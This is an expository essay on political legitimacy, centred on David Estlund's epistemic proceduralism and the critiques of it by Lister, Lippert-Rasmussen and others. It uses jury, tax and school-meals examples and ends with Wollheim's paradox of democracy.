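# Accepting a decision procedure versus accepting each verdict it produces

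## Procedures, verdicts and what makes a decision legitimate

A person can accept a decision procedure and still think that one of its decisions is wrong. A voter may do this after losing a referendum, and a lawyer after a trial. Several theories of political legitimacy rest on this combination of attitudes. Their common question is whether people subject to power must be able to accept the way decisions are made or every decision that results. The central work is *Democratic Authority* (2008) by the American philosopher David Estlund, whose first chapter centers on two examples.

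In one, a jury hears a criminal case. The lawyers present evidence and cross-examine the witnesses, the jurors deliberate, nobody breaks a rule, and the jury convicts a man who did not commit the crime. Estlund holds that the conviction still has moral force, within limits. A jailer who privately thinks the man innocent should not open his cell, just as a vigilante should not punish a guilty person whom a jury has acquitted. (By chapter VIII he is more cautious. He argues there only for the duty not to punish the acquitted, and leaves open whether jailers have a matching duty to hold the wrongly convicted.)

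The other example is a tax law, passed by a properly functioning democracy, that charges one citizen more than is just. There was ample debate, and her objections got a hearing and an answer, though she rightly thinks the answer was poor. She can still live decently on what is left. Estlund thinks the state may collect the tax and that she ought to pay it.

### The terms

A *procedure* is a standing way of reaching decisions, such as majority vote or jury trial, described apart from what it decides. In this report, a *verdict* is any single decision that a procedure produces, such as a tax law passed by majority vote or a conviction by a jury.

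To call either verdict mistaken, one needs a test that does not depend on what the jury or the legislature decided. The conviction is mistaken if the man didn't do it, and the tax is mistaken if it differs from what a just tax would be. Such a test is a *procedure-independent standard*. Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), requires only that the standard be logically independent of the actual procedure behind the decision, not of every procedure one could imagine. If someone thinks a just tax is whatever free and equal citizens would agree on after ideal discussion, that is still a procedure-independent standard, because a real legislature may choose something else. The idea also doesn't need an elaborate theory of moral truth. Estlund assumes only that if, say, gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust.

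Whether the state may enforce a verdict is a separate moral question from whether the person subject to it has a duty to comply. A decision has *legitimacy* if the process that produced it makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce it. *Authority* is the moral power to create a duty to comply by issuing a command. If it would be wrong to jail a taxpayer for refusing to pay a tax, the tax lacks legitimacy. If the demand puts her under no obligation to pay, it lacks authority. Such an obligation can have any weight, and other obligations may outweigh it. A state that lacked both legitimacy and authority might still have the power to make her pay.

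Authority can exist without legitimacy. Estlund grounds authority in *normative consent*, meaning consent that a person would have been morally wrong to refuse, and this allows a command to create a duty even where coercion would be impermissible. He is unsure whether legitimacy can exist without authority. Other writers use the words differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry lists three ideas that go by the name "legitimate authority": justified coercion, the power to generate duties, and a right to rule matched by a duty to obey. Estlund's "legitimacy" is close to the first, and his "authority" to the second.

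### Experts, bosses and acceptability

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than the rest which ones they are, but he denies that those people may therefore rule. He calls the inference from "this person would rule better" to "this person is a legitimate ruler" the *expert/boss fallacy*. Patients defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. Religion is a harder case. Estlund argues that even if the pope has a direct line to God's will, it does not follow that Catholics may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund (2009) explains in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, a short overview of the book, that the obstacle is the atheist's not accepting that the supposed expert is one, and not exactly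 her failure to consent.

The atheist's doubt can block the expert's claim only if some objections count even when they are mistaken. Such objections count under the *qualified acceptability requirement*, the principle that coercive power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A point of view is qualified if objections based on it can defeat a political justification, even if the point of view is mistaken. Objections that depend on a disqualified point of view, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others, cannot defeat a justification.

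*Acceptance* is what people in fact endorse, which a survey could measure. *Acceptability* is a moral test of whether someone with a given outlook could endorse a justification. A justification can pass this test even if many people reject it, as long as their objections all depend on disqualified outlooks. It can also fail even if everyone alive accepts it, because someone with a qualified outlook could reject it.

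If legitimacy required everyone's actual acceptance, almost no law would be legitimate, since someone objects to nearly everything in politics. Estlund does not think this refutes the requirement. He points out that a refusal of sexual contact is decisive however bad the reasons for it, so nobody can simply assume that poor objections never count. He avoids the difficulty by treating qualified acceptability as only a necessary condition. A law is illegitimate if its justification fails this test, but a law that passes may have to meet other conditions too.

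The test applies to justifications, and a law may be justified by the procedure that produced it. In that case, an overtaxed citizen can have a respectable objection to the tax without making it illegitimate.

### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

How far a procedure can justify its verdicts depends partly on what kind of procedure it is. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) sorted procedures by whether there is an independent criterion for the right result and whether any procedure is sure to reach that result.

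*Perfect* procedural justice has both an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure sure to produce it. For example, if the fair way to share a cake is to divide it equally, one person can cut it and take the last piece. A cutter who wants as much cake as possible and can cut evenly will make the slices equal. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

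A criminal trial is his example of *imperfect* procedural justice. The right result is a conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no feasible set of rules guarantees it. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man without anyone being at fault.

In *pure* procedural justice, there is no criterion for a fair outcome independent of the procedure. If people gamble voluntarily, without cheating, on bets with an expected gain of zero (win a pound on heads, lose a pound on tails), any resulting distribution of the cash is fair. But the betting must actually take place. Almost any distribution could have come from a run of fair bets, so that possibility alone does not justify a distribution. Estlund gives the example of a man who stakes his watch on a coin flip with his uncle, who intends to take the watch regardless. The nephew loses, and the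 uncle takes the watch without learning the result. Although the uncle won the flip, he did not take the watch because of it, so the fairness of the flip does not justify his taking it.

### Three theories of the mistaken verdict

Rawls classed the trial as an imperfect procedure. Scholars disagree about how to classify a democratic vote and what that classification implies for the laws it produces.

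On a *correctness theory*, a verdict is legitimate only if it is right by a procedure-independent standard. Rousseau is the classic example. He thought that majority votes in a well-ordered community discover the "general will" common to all citizens, and that their results are legitimate because, and only when, they are correct. Estlund objects that even good democracies pass many unjust laws, all of which would lack legitimacy on this theory. He also objects that people who disagree about justice would disagree about which laws the state may enforce. After a close vote, nearly half the citizens might deny that the new law was legitimate, many of them from qualified points of view. Estlund considers this second objection conclusive, but it is so only for someone who already accepts the qualified acceptability requirement. As he concedes in his 1997 essay, controversy alone need not be a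 problem for a correctness theorist, who can reply that the dissenters are wrong.

*Fair proceduralism* treats the vote much as Rawls treats the bet. Each person gets an equal say, and the verdict is legitimate because the procedure was fair. The view is attractive because nobody has to defend a contested standard of justice, and because it matters less if voters are selfish or badly informed.

In *epistemic proceduralism*, Estlund's own view, there is a right answer that the procedure may miss, as in a trial, but the verdict's legitimacy comes from the procedure, as in a bet. Verdicts are legitimate because all qualified points of view can accept that the procedure tends to decide correctly. The procedure still has this tendency when it errs, so its mistaken verdicts are legitimate too. Estlund calls the tendency the procedure's *epistemic value* and requires only a modest amount of it.

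The table applies each of the three theories to the two examples. Fair proceduralism is a theory of democracy, so its entry for the trial extends the theory beyond democracy.

| Theory | The wrongful conviction | The unjust tax |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness theory | Illegitimate: the man did not do it, and a proper trial cannot change that | Illegitimate: the law takes more than justice allows |
| Fair proceduralism | Legitimate if the trial treated the parties fairly, whether or not trials tend to find the truth | Legitimate, because every citizen had an equal say |
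| Epistemic proceduralism | Legitimate, within limits, because proper trials tend to reach correct verdicts | Legitimate, within limits, because the democratic procedure tends towards just laws |

### Why fairness alone is not enough

Fair proceduralism and epistemic proceduralism agree about both examples, so the examples can't decide between them. Estlund's main argument is to ask why, if fairness is what makes a vote legitimate, we shouldn't flip a coin instead. Candidates and proposals would come forward as they do now, but a random choice would replace every vote, up to and including the final election or referendum. This would save the cost of campaigns, televised debates and polling day. It would also be perfectly fair, in the sense that everyone has an equal chance of changing the outcome, "since no one has any." A fair proceduralist should therefore find the result as legitimate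 as that of an election. Estlund thinks this is impossible to accept, and the trial example supports him, because it is hard to see why a jailer should act on a conviction decided by a coin flip. The natural explanation is that we expect people's views to be more intelligent than a coin flip, even if not by much.

A fair proceduralist may answer that majority rule responds to what people want, whereas the coin flip ignores it. In Chapter IV of the book, Estlund calls a procedure *fully anonymous* if no change in any feature of the participants, including their preferences and votes, would alter the result. The coin flip is fully anonymous, but majority rule is not, because its result depends on what the votes are for, even though it doesn't depend on who casts them. Counting votes may be an excellent idea, but the reason for it is that outcomes should go the way more people prefer, which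 is already a procedure-independent standard. The fair proceduralist can admit this and reply that the standard is at least modest, and far less contentious than a theory of justice. Estlund agrees that the argument should be about how contentious the standards are. The coin flip defeats the claim that fairness is *sufficient*, but it does not settle which further standards are too controversial to use.

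Adding public debate before the vote does not make fairness a sufficient basis for legitimacy either. In the 1997 essay, Estlund imagines a *post-deliberative coin flip*, in which citizens debate and then a random draw selects among all the options that still have a supporter. Anyone who values debate only for its fairness has no reason to prefer a vote to the draw. The book adds a game of darts in which every citizen throws at a board with the options written on it, and the option with the most darts wins. Everyone gets an equal chance to use whatever skill they have, as they do in a debate. Anyone who thinks persuasion is a better way than darts to choose a law has to suppose that persuasion has some connection with good reasons.

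Estlund's explanation for why fairness seems to matter so much is that people fall back on it. In his example, a group on an island is deciding whether to hike to the other side. If they all know the right answer, nobody asks for a fair procedure. If they disagree but all recognise an expert, the expert can decide. If they recognise no expert, they may still agree that sending scouts would help. They fall back on equal treatment only when they can't agree on any way of finding out. Epistemic proceduralism stops at the scouting stage, because Estlund claims that all qualified points of view can accept democratic discussion and voting as a way of finding out.

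Some defenders of equality would reject an earlier step in the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Singer's view that voting is a fair compromise among people who each claim, in effect, to be dictator, and Thomas Christiano's view that an equal say lets citizens see that others are treating them as equals. Both can reply to the coin-flip example that people who draw lots have an equal chance but no say. Estlund challenges them to explain what a say is worth if it does not improve the decision.

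## What must be acceptable: the procedure, each law, or each application

Epistemic proceduralism can work only if people who disagree about laws can still agree about the procedure that makes them. Estlund argues for this in several chapters of *Democratic Authority*, mainly II, III and VI. His argument has five steps:

1. The state may coerce people only if there is a justification for doing so that all qualified points of view can accept.
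2. Qualified points of view disagree about which laws are just.
3. So the state cannot justify enforcing a law by claiming that the law is just.
4. All qualified points of view can accept that a proper democratic procedure has some tendency to produce just laws.
5. So a law may be legitimate because of the procedure that produced it, even though some qualified points of view reject its content.

The last step contains "may" because the acceptability requirement is only a necessary condition of legitimacy. Estlund still has to show that such a procedure permits the state to enforce its laws and obliges citizens to obey them, which he tries to do in chapter VIII.

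A critic can reject the acceptability requirement in the first step by arguing that if the case for a law has true premises and sound reasoning, it doesn't matter that some people mistakenly reject one of the premises. Estlund answers by examining an argument for compulsory Bible study. Its premises are that Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance and that the state ought to make schools teach all such truths. It concludes that the state ought to make schools teach Christianity, however many people disagree. But the second premise could be false, and then the argument fails even if Christianity is true. The acceptability requirement is itself a claim about what is true, so caring about the truth gives no special reason to side with the critic.

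This defends the requirement against one objection, but Estlund admits that it doesn't prove the requirement. Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, thinks that nothing else in Estlund's book does either. He points out that after a traffic accident, knowing first aid is usually enough to put someone in charge. So it is not obvious that knowing better never puts someone in charge, and Estlund can't assume this to support a requirement that is meant to establish it. The accident is a better example of authority than of legitimacy, because bystanders may have a duty to follow the first-aider's instructions, but the first-aider has no right to lock up those who refuse. Still, Jay is right that the argument starts from the requirement instead of establishing it.

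The disagreement in the second step is partly about what justice is and partly about which laws would achieve it. Two citizens might both believe that every child should have a fair start in life but disagree about whether a particular tax would help. Estlund expects disagreement about particular laws to continue even if some theory of justice were acceptable to all qualified points of view.

### How a law gets its justification

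On Estlund's view, every law needs a justification that all qualified points of view can accept. But the justification can appeal to the procedure that produced the law, without mentioning anything good about the law itself. So it is slightly wrong to summarise the argument as "the procedure has to be acceptable, but the laws don't."

Suppose a legislature votes 55 to 45 for a bill that raises income tax to pay for free school meals. Dana is a libertarian, who thinks that the state should do little more than protect people and their property. She thinks it unjust to tax one family to feed another family's children. Assume that her point of view is qualified. The bill's supporters might say that the law is just because every child has a claim to a decent meal. Dana can reject this, so it can't make the law legitimate. The procedural justification makes different claims:

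- The legislature passed the bill by a proper democratic procedure.
- That procedure tends to produce just laws.
- The state may enforce the laws that such a procedure produces, within limits.

Dana can believe that the bill is unjust without denying any of these claims. Because her objection to the law does not challenge this justification for it, Estlund can hold that laws can be legitimate "even if there are qualified objections to the laws." But if Dana showed that a clerk had miscounted the votes, the justification would fail for this bill only, and if she showed that the legislature did no better than chance, it would fail for every law the legislature had passed.

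Estlund treats the rules for public discussion as a separate question, so the bill's supporters can keep talking about children's claims in a debate. But they can't rely on those claims alone to make enforcement legitimate.

After the bill becomes law, the tax office sends Dana a demand for £600. This is a further decision, and it can be wrong even if the law is just. Dana might accept the calculation but think the law unjust, while her neighbour might have no objection to the law but find that the office has counted income he never received. Estlund applies the acceptability requirement at every stage of justification, from principles of justice through constitutional provisions and laws to administrative policies. If we extend his list to single applications, each tax demand also needs an acceptable justification, which will depend partly on the legislature and partly on the tax office's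 own procedure. The legislature's tendency to pass just laws is no evidence that officials apply them accurately, so accepting the way a country makes its laws does not commit anyone to accepting the way it applies them.

### What everyone has to be able to accept

Estlund requires that two things be acceptable to all qualified points of view, the claim that the procedure has epistemic value and the conception of justice that the procedure is supposed to be good at following. He is less sure that a shared conception is needed, calling it "probably required," and his reason for it is practical. If members of each religious and philosophical school judged bills by their own account of true justice, they would spend their debates arguing about justice in general and make little progress on the bill. With a public conception of justice, they could think about the bill together. If no conception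 were acceptable to all qualified points of view, citizens would have to address true justice directly. Estlund assumes that this won't be necessary, because citizens already roughly share a public conception.

A law can therefore be mistaken in two ways. The legislature may misapply the public conception of justice, or it may correctly apply a conception that is itself wrong. The procedure's epistemic value gives some protection against the first mistake but none against the second.

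Estlund's requirements for the procedure changed between 1997 and 2008. In the 1997 essay, he required a fair procedure that "all reasonable citizens" could accept as epistemically the best of the procedures that are better than random. In the 2008 book, he no longer makes fairness a separate condition, the procedure need only be the best "or close to it," and he writes of qualified points of view instead of reasonable citizens. He changed the term because of the everyday meaning of "reasonable." Many people who are reasonable in that sense might reject his rather technical views about legitimacy, and he does not want to treat their objections as decisive just because they are reasonable in that sense.

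Dropping fairness as a condition of legitimacy has larger consequences. Estlund can no longer object simply that giving some citizens extra votes would be unfair to the others. He has to show that someone with a qualified point of view could reject the case for extra votes, so his whole defence of equal voting depends on the acceptability requirement.

### Other views about what people must accept

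In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls applied a similar test to constitutions. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is fully proper only when officials exercise it in accordance with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, may reasonably be expected to endorse. The essentials are the basic structure of government and citizens' basic rights. An ordinary tax law does not have to pass the test itself if it is made under a constitution that does. This is close to Estlund's view, but Rawls's principle does not require that the constitution tend to produce correct decisions.

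The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued for a similar structure on different grounds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked what voting rules a self-interested person would agree to before knowing which issues would come up. Requiring more votes makes it less likely that others will impose a harmful decision on her, but it also makes agreement slower and harder to reach. She should want the rule that minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and of reaching agreement.

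Suppose, using invented figures, that she expects bad tax laws to cost her 30 under simple majority rule, 12 under a two-thirds rule, and nothing under unanimity, where she has a veto. If bargaining costs her 10, 20 and 60 under the same rules, the totals are 40, 32 and 60, so she should want a two-thirds rule for taxes. For street names, bad decisions might cost her only 4, 2 and 0. The totals are then 14, 22 and 60, and simple majority is best. Buchanan and Tullock thought people could agree on such rules unanimously, or nearly so, because nobody can be sure which side of future votes they will be on. After that, a majority can settle ordinary questions. Agreement here means what people would choose in their own interests, whereas Estlund's acceptability is a moral test. Buchanan and Tullock also have no independent standard of justice that the votes are supposed to track.

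The philosophers Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier apply the test to laws themselves. In a 2009 article they argue that a law is legitimate only if it is acceptable to everyone with a qualified point of view, though people's reasons for accepting it may differ. A churchgoer might accept a ban on Sunday trading because of the Sabbath, and a trade unionist because shop workers need a day off. The political theorist Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, calls this a *convergence* view. Estlund holds a *consensus* view, on which everyone must be able to accept the same reasons. Gaus and Vallier do not expect voters to work out which laws everyone could accept. They leave that to the people who design institutions, who should arrange them so that citizens and legislators pursuing their own aims end up making legitimate laws.

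The table applies these views to the school-meals tax, which passed by 55 votes to 45 over Dana's objection.

| View | What has to be acceptable | What happens to the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | The essentials of the constitution, to citizens as free and equal | Legitimate, if the constitution passes the test and the tax is within it |
| Estlund | The procedure's epistemic value and the public conception of justice, to all qualified points of view | Legitimate, within limits, because of the procedure |
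| Buchanan and Tullock | The voting rule, to everyone or nearly everyone who will live under it | Stands if the agreed rule for taxes is a simple majority, fails if it is two-thirds |
| Gaus and Vallier | The law itself, to all qualified points of view, each for its own reasons | Illegitimate, if Dana reasonably prefers having no such law |

### Why the default matters

Under Gaus and Vallier's view, Dana can block the tax even if she is the only person in the country who objects. This is because a unanimity requirement, as Lister points out, needs a *default*, meaning the option that takes effect if nobody can find one that everyone accepts. For someone worried about coercion, the natural default is to have no law, so the tax fails if Dana objects. Under majority rule, it makes no difference which option we call the default, since the option with more votes wins.

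The result changes if we apply the same requirement to a larger choice, which Lister calls zooming out. We can compare whole systems of property law, one with redistribution and one without, instead of considering the tax separately. The default is then no property law at all. Dana would hate the redistributive system, but she would probably prefer it to a country where nobody's property is safe. Those who support free meals would likewise prefer the libertarian system to none. Since everyone accepts either system over the default, a vote can choose between them, and the school-meals tax can win. Gaus himself makes a similar argument about defence and criminal justice, where every reasonable person would rather have some common policy than private armies and vigilantes.

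A libertarian can reply that if power needs a justification acceptable to everyone, so does more power. We could rank the options by how much coercion they involve and require unanimity for each step up. Everyone accepts the step from no property law to the libertarian system, and Dana refuses the next one. But people disagree about whether redistribution is a step up. The state forcibly takes some of Dana's money for school meals, but without the tax it would forcibly protect the same money from people who need it. Lister gives a clearer example from criminal law. If a country that bans assault in public also bans domestic assault, it forbids something new, but it also stops treating a person who defends a beaten spouse as an attacker. The new law makes the state more active in one way and less active in another.

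The choice of default also affects Estlund's argument, although he asks whether people can accept that the procedure tends to decide correctly, not just whether they prefer it to anarchy. Dana might accept democratic decisions about police and courts but deny that a legislature has any tendency to get redistribution right. She thinks justice forbids redistribution altogether, so giving a legislature the power to redistribute can only do harm. She might accept democracy if we treat it as a single procedure, but she won't accept democratic control of taxes if we treat that as a separate procedure.

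Estlund can answer that the procedure has to follow the public conception of justice, not Dana's own. But if her point of view is qualified, that conception also has to be acceptable to her. He therefore needs either a public conception that allows redistribution and libertarians can accept, or a reason to disqualify libertarians. He assumes that a shared conception exists but doesn't say what it contains. Lister concludes that the acceptability requirement may justify democratic government but leave it very little to decide.

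### Disagreement about procedures

A more general objection is that people also disagree reasonably about procedures. For example, they disagree about whether courts or parliament should have the last word on rights, and whether to use proportional representation or single-member districts. If disagreement prevents us from justifying a law by its correctness, it also seems to prevent us from justifying a procedure by its accuracy. We can call this the *asymmetry objection*, because the argument seems to treat disagreement about laws and about procedures differently for no good reason.

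In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that citizens disagree about justice and rights as sincerely as they do about religion, and that political philosophers were wrong to treat their own theories of justice as exempt from this disagreement. People who disagree still need common laws, so Waldron favoured letting a legislature decide by majority vote. He recognised that people also disagree about voting procedures, but a society has to use some procedure to act at all.

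In a 2000 critical essay on Waldron's book, Thomas Christiano argued that this leads to a regress. Suppose citizens disagree about the school-meals tax and agree to settle it by a procedure. They then disagree about whether that procedure should be a vote in the legislature or a court ruling, so they need another procedure to choose between those, and they disagree about that one too. If every disagreement has to go to a further procedure, they never decide anything. If they stop somewhere, they impose a procedure that some of them reasonably reject, and it is then hard to see why they couldn't have imposed the right tax law in the first place. Christiano stops the regress at his principle of public equality, which he thinks justifies democracy even to those who would prefer something else.

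Estlund avoids the literal regress because the acceptability requirement is not a procedure that anyone carries out. In his words, the process "never really takes place." But he still has to show that democracy passes the test, and in chapter II he raises the asymmetry objection against himself. He has argued that any claim to superior wisdom is open to qualified disagreement, and the objection is that there could also be qualified disagreement about whether majority rule is a good way to find the right answer.

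He replies in part that he claims only modest epistemic value for democracy, much less than a defender of expert rule needs to claim for the experts.

Even the modest claim could be controversial if it depended on judgments about people. In the 1997 essay, Estlund noted that any list of criteria for deciding whether the average voter is better than random would be as controversial as a list of experts. He proposed to argue instead from the circumstances of debate, such as that everyone may take part and that people judge an argument the same way whoever makes it. A citizen can accept that debate under such conditions tends to improve decisions without taking a view about who is wise. This makes the claim about procedures easier to accept than a claim about experts. But Estlund did not try to prove that the conditions are enough to give democracy even modest epistemic value, and the asymmetry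 is plausible only if they are.

### Invidious comparisons

The other part of the reply compares democracy with unequal voting. Estlund uses *invidious comparison* for a claim that some citizens are politically wiser than others, offered as a reason for giving them more power. He argues that such comparisons carry an extra burden of justification. Majority rule needs justifying because the majority on each question rules over the minority. Unequal voting needs justifying for the same reason, and also because it "formally and permanently" places some people under others. If nobody can justify this additional relationship to all qualified points of view, the default is to do without it, which leaves equal votes.

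Jay objects that majorities have authority over minorities in a democracy too. He takes Estlund to be denying this, although Estlund grants it in the same passage. The objection is stronger when applied to a permanent minority, such as a linguistic group that makes up a fifth of the population and loses every vote on the language used in schools. Its members have equal votes, and no law subordinates them, but the majority will rule them on this subject for the foreseeable future. Estlund can say that they are not *formally* subordinate, but he then has to explain why the formal difference matters so much. He can't simply appeal to the fairness of equal votes, since fairness is no longer one of his conditions.

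Estlund thinks the most serious test for his view is a proposal by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill to give extra votes to people with more education. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that no qualified point of view could deny that a well-educated population tends to rule itself more wisely. His *demographic objection* is that giving the educated more votes still might not lead to wiser decisions, because educated people may have other features in common that make their judgment worse. If education has mostly gone to certain races and classes, extra votes for the educated increase the influence of those groups' biases. Literacy tests in the American South kept many poor black citizens from voting, and so deprived the process of people who had seen a leading form of injustice up close.

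Mill could try to correct the sample by giving extra votes to a group of educated people who match the whole population in race, class and gender. A doubter might then ask about religion, and Mill could correct for that too, but the doubter can always suspect a further bias that nobody has identified. Estlund thinks this suspicion can be enough, because he needs only a qualified point of view that could deny that the educated would vote better, not proof that they would vote badly.

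Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that this standard makes it too easy to object. His main argument concerns what he calls the coherence requirement. If we must choose between equal and unequal votes, an objection to unequal votes that applies just as well to equal votes is not a good reason to prefer either, and he thinks it should not count as qualified. The suspicion of unknown bias is such an objection. A small educated group may have biases that nobody has noticed, but so may the whole electorate, and the general population has at times been more prejudiced than its educated members.

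This seems right about suspicions without evidence. Estlund must reply that the two cases are not parallel, because only unequal votes carry the extra burden. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that they do, and he cites a similar criticism by the political philosopher Jonathan Quong. So the argument about unknown biases depends on the argument about burdens and cannot support it.

Lippert-Rasmussen accepts the demographic objection where there is evidence of bias, but he points out that education can also correlate with traits that improve judgment. If surveys showed that educated people were less racially biased than others, the demographic facts would support Mill. He also notes that most people, apparently including Estlund, accept that children cannot vote, although adult voters may well spend too much on diseases of old age and too little on schools. If a possible bias is enough to rule out extra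 votes for graduates, it is hard to see why it doesn't rule out giving all the votes to adults.

Some unequal schemes are also much milder than rule by a small elite. Judges' votes might count for more in a referendum on criminal justice, and teachers' votes in one on education. Each person would then have more power on some questions and less on others, so nobody would be permanently ruled by the same people on every subject, which was what made unequal voting seem worse than majority rule. Estlund could still object that each referendum formally ranks some citizens above others, but the objection is weaker when the ranking changes with the subject.

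Lippert-Rasmussen, who does not recommend rule by experts, thinks expertise doesn't automatically justify power for a simpler reason: people may comply more willingly with decisions they helped to make. A democracy's second-best policy may work better with everyone's cooperation than an expert's best policy would without it. But this supports equal votes only where it is true, and Estlund wanted an argument that would hold even if rule by experts would work better.

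### The requirement applied to itself

Because we use the acceptability requirement to justify political power, Estlund holds that it must pass its own test. All qualified points of view must be able to accept it, including its account of who is qualified. To show that this is a real constraint, he imagines a version in which the qualified are all the people with red hair. Most redheads would reject this version as ridiculous, so it would fail its own test.

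The requirement passes its own test only if there is a group whose members all agree that they, and nobody else, can block a justification. Estlund calls such a group *insular*. But there could be many insular groups. The Branch Davidians, a small religious sect, might all agree that only Branch Davidians have this power, and their version of the requirement would then pass its own test as well as any liberal version. Estlund concludes that acceptability is not enough, and that a defender of the requirement must also claim that one version of it is *true*.

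He uses a criminal trial to explain why this claim is unavoidable. Suppose the police find a receipt that disproves the defendant's alibi, but they find it in an illegal search. The judge excludes the receipt, and both sides agree to treat the alibi as a fact. It is right to proceed as if the alibi were true, even though it is false. But it must actually be true that this is the right way to proceed, or there would be no good reason to do so. In the same way, a society may rely on a false public conception of justice only if a true principle permits it.

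Lister doubts that any plausible group is insular. He pictures points of view arranged along a line. Suppose the line runs from 1 to 10, views 3 to 8 are qualified, and people recognise views up to three places from their own. Someone who holds view 3 then recognises views 1 and 2, which are not qualified, and rejects views 7 and 8, which are. For the group to be insular, that person would have to accept view 8, five places away, and reject view 2, right next to their own. Narrowing the group to views 5 and 6 doesn't make it insular, because the people who hold them recognise each other's views but also several outside the group.

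Estlund's quick solution is to count people as qualified only if they accept the correct account of who is qualified, so that there can be no qualified disagreement about it. Lister objects that this makes the requirement pass its own test by definition. Because the requirement cannot fail, Estlund has in effect exempted it from the demand he makes of every other principle. Lister's objection seems correct, though it may not be very damaging. Estlund already holds that the requirement must be true as well as acceptable, and he could defend it as true. But he would then be enforcing it on some people who conscientiously reject it, a position he calls dogmatic and was trying to avoid.

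Lister considers ways of openly exempting the requirement from its own test or making it easier to satisfy. We could apply it only to reasons *for* using state power, so that people may oppose a law for any reason. Since the requirement limits state power, it would no longer have to pass. But this would allow a government to stop enforcing contracts because it wanted citizens to be less materialistic, a policy Socrates suggests in Plato's *Republic*. Lister thinks this aim is none of the state's business. We could instead adopt the convergence view, on which laws have to be acceptable but the principles behind them don't. That brings back Dana's veto over the school-meals tax, unless we apply the test to larger packages of law.

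The remaining option, which Lister finds the most plausible, comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel suggested in 1987 that a use of power need only be *defensible* on the basis of values that nobody can reasonably reject, even if people disagree about how to weigh and apply those values. This test is much easier to pass. The supporters of free school meals could appeal to children's welfare and equal opportunity, and Dana's disagreement about how much weight these deserve would not defeat their case.

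Estlund cannot accept Nagel's standard without giving up much of his argument. If laws need only a plausible defence from shared values, many laws can meet the requirement directly, and their justification no longer has to depend on the procedure. He would also lose the demographic objection, his reply to Mill. Wise government is a value everyone can share, and it is at least plausible that educated voters would promote it. The objection works because one qualified person's doubt is enough to defeat the case for extra votes, but it would not be enough under Nagel's standard.

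## Supporting the outcome of a vote while believing it wrong

Suppose the school-meals tax goes to a referendum, and Dana votes against it and loses. She accepts majority rule, so she thinks the government should now introduce the tax. But she still believes the tax is unjust, so she also thinks the government should not introduce it. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim argued in a 1962 essay, "A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy", that a citizen in this position seems to contradict herself. He pictured democracy as a machine that combines citizens' choices between policies and returns one policy.

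González-Ricoy (2017), in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, sets out the citizen's beliefs in four steps:

1. The state ought to enact policy A.
2. The state ought to enact whichever policy the majority chooses.
3. The majority has chosen policy B, which is incompatible with A.
4. So the state ought to enact policy B.

For Dana, A is having no tax and B is the tax. She voted for A because she believes step 1, and as a democrat she believes step 2. After the vote, she seems to have to believe step 4 as well, although the state can't enact both policies. González-Ricoy points out that the puzzle extends beyond majority rule to someone who thinks the state should enact whatever the pope, a panel of experts or a lottery chooses.

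Wollheim's own solution distinguishes two kinds of moral principle. A *direct* principle applies to a general kind of action, such as murder, lying or birth control. An *oblique* principle applies to actions because of a property that someone's will or an institution's decision has given them, such as being what the majority chose. Dana's belief that taxing one family to feed another's children is unjust is a direct principle, and her belief in majority rule is an oblique one. Wollheim suggested that "A ought to be the case" and "B ought to be the case" are compatible if one expresses a direct principle, the other follows from an oblique principle, and the two principles are themselves compatible.

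González-Ricoy thinks Wollheim was right to separate the two kinds of principle but, citing the political theorist Donald Weiss, objects that Wollheim didn't explain how their properties differ. This is a serious gap, because knowing where two beliefs came from doesn't show that they are compatible. A doctor may think that she ought to stay with a dying patient (a direct principle) and that she ought to obey a court summons for the same hour (an oblique one), but she can't do both. Wollheim's proviso doesn't help, since it assumes that the principles are compatible, which is much of what the paradox puts in doubt.

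### Preferences that depend on the majority

We could deny that Dana ever held the belief in step 1. Perhaps she only thought that the state ought to reject the tax *if most people agreed*. Most people didn't, so she no longer objects to it.

Some voters do behave like this, because they follow the polls or conclude that so many people would not support a policy without good reason. González-Ricoy's main objection is that not everybody could do so. He imagines Mary, who distrusts her own judgment in restaurants and votes for whichever dish she expects her friends to order. This works as long as some of her friends know what they want. If they are all like Mary, each choice depends on the others and nothing determines what they order. In the same way, if every voter favoured whatever the majority favoured, a unanimous vote for the tax and a unanimous vote against it would be equally stable.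 Wollheim rejected the conditional reading for the related reason that the machine has nothing to combine unless people put in preferences about the policies themselves.

González-Ricoy admits that in real democracies enough people vote on their own opinions to settle the result, but a milder problem remains. Suppose that 95 of 100 voters wait to see how the other five lean, and the five split three to two in favour of the tax. The tax then passes by 98 votes to 2. This result is determinate, but it reflects only five people's judgment, which makes it a poor one for anybody who values voting as a way of finding the right answer. His further claim, that votes like Mary's have less moral weight, is less convincing, because distrust of one's own judgment can be a good reason for following other people's.

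The conditional reply also leaves out the person the paradox is about. People often vote for a policy knowing that it will lose, and then campaign against the winning policy without denying that it is the law. Jeremy Waldron thought that an account of the law's authority had to cover people who believe they have good reason to think the legislature mistaken. If we say that Dana's opposition was always conditional, we attribute a different opinion to her and don't explain how she can keep the one she has.

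### Supporting the procedure as a means

Weiss proposed in 1973 keeping step 1 and weakening what Dana accepts about the result. She can think that the state ought to have rejected the tax and that people ought to pay it now because obeying the law has good consequences. These beliefs don't conflict, since enacting a law and obeying it are different acts. The American philosopher Richard Arneson holds the more radical view that democracy is worth having only for its results. He thinks anyone with the power to put the correct policy into effect should do so, even if the people affected don't all agree.

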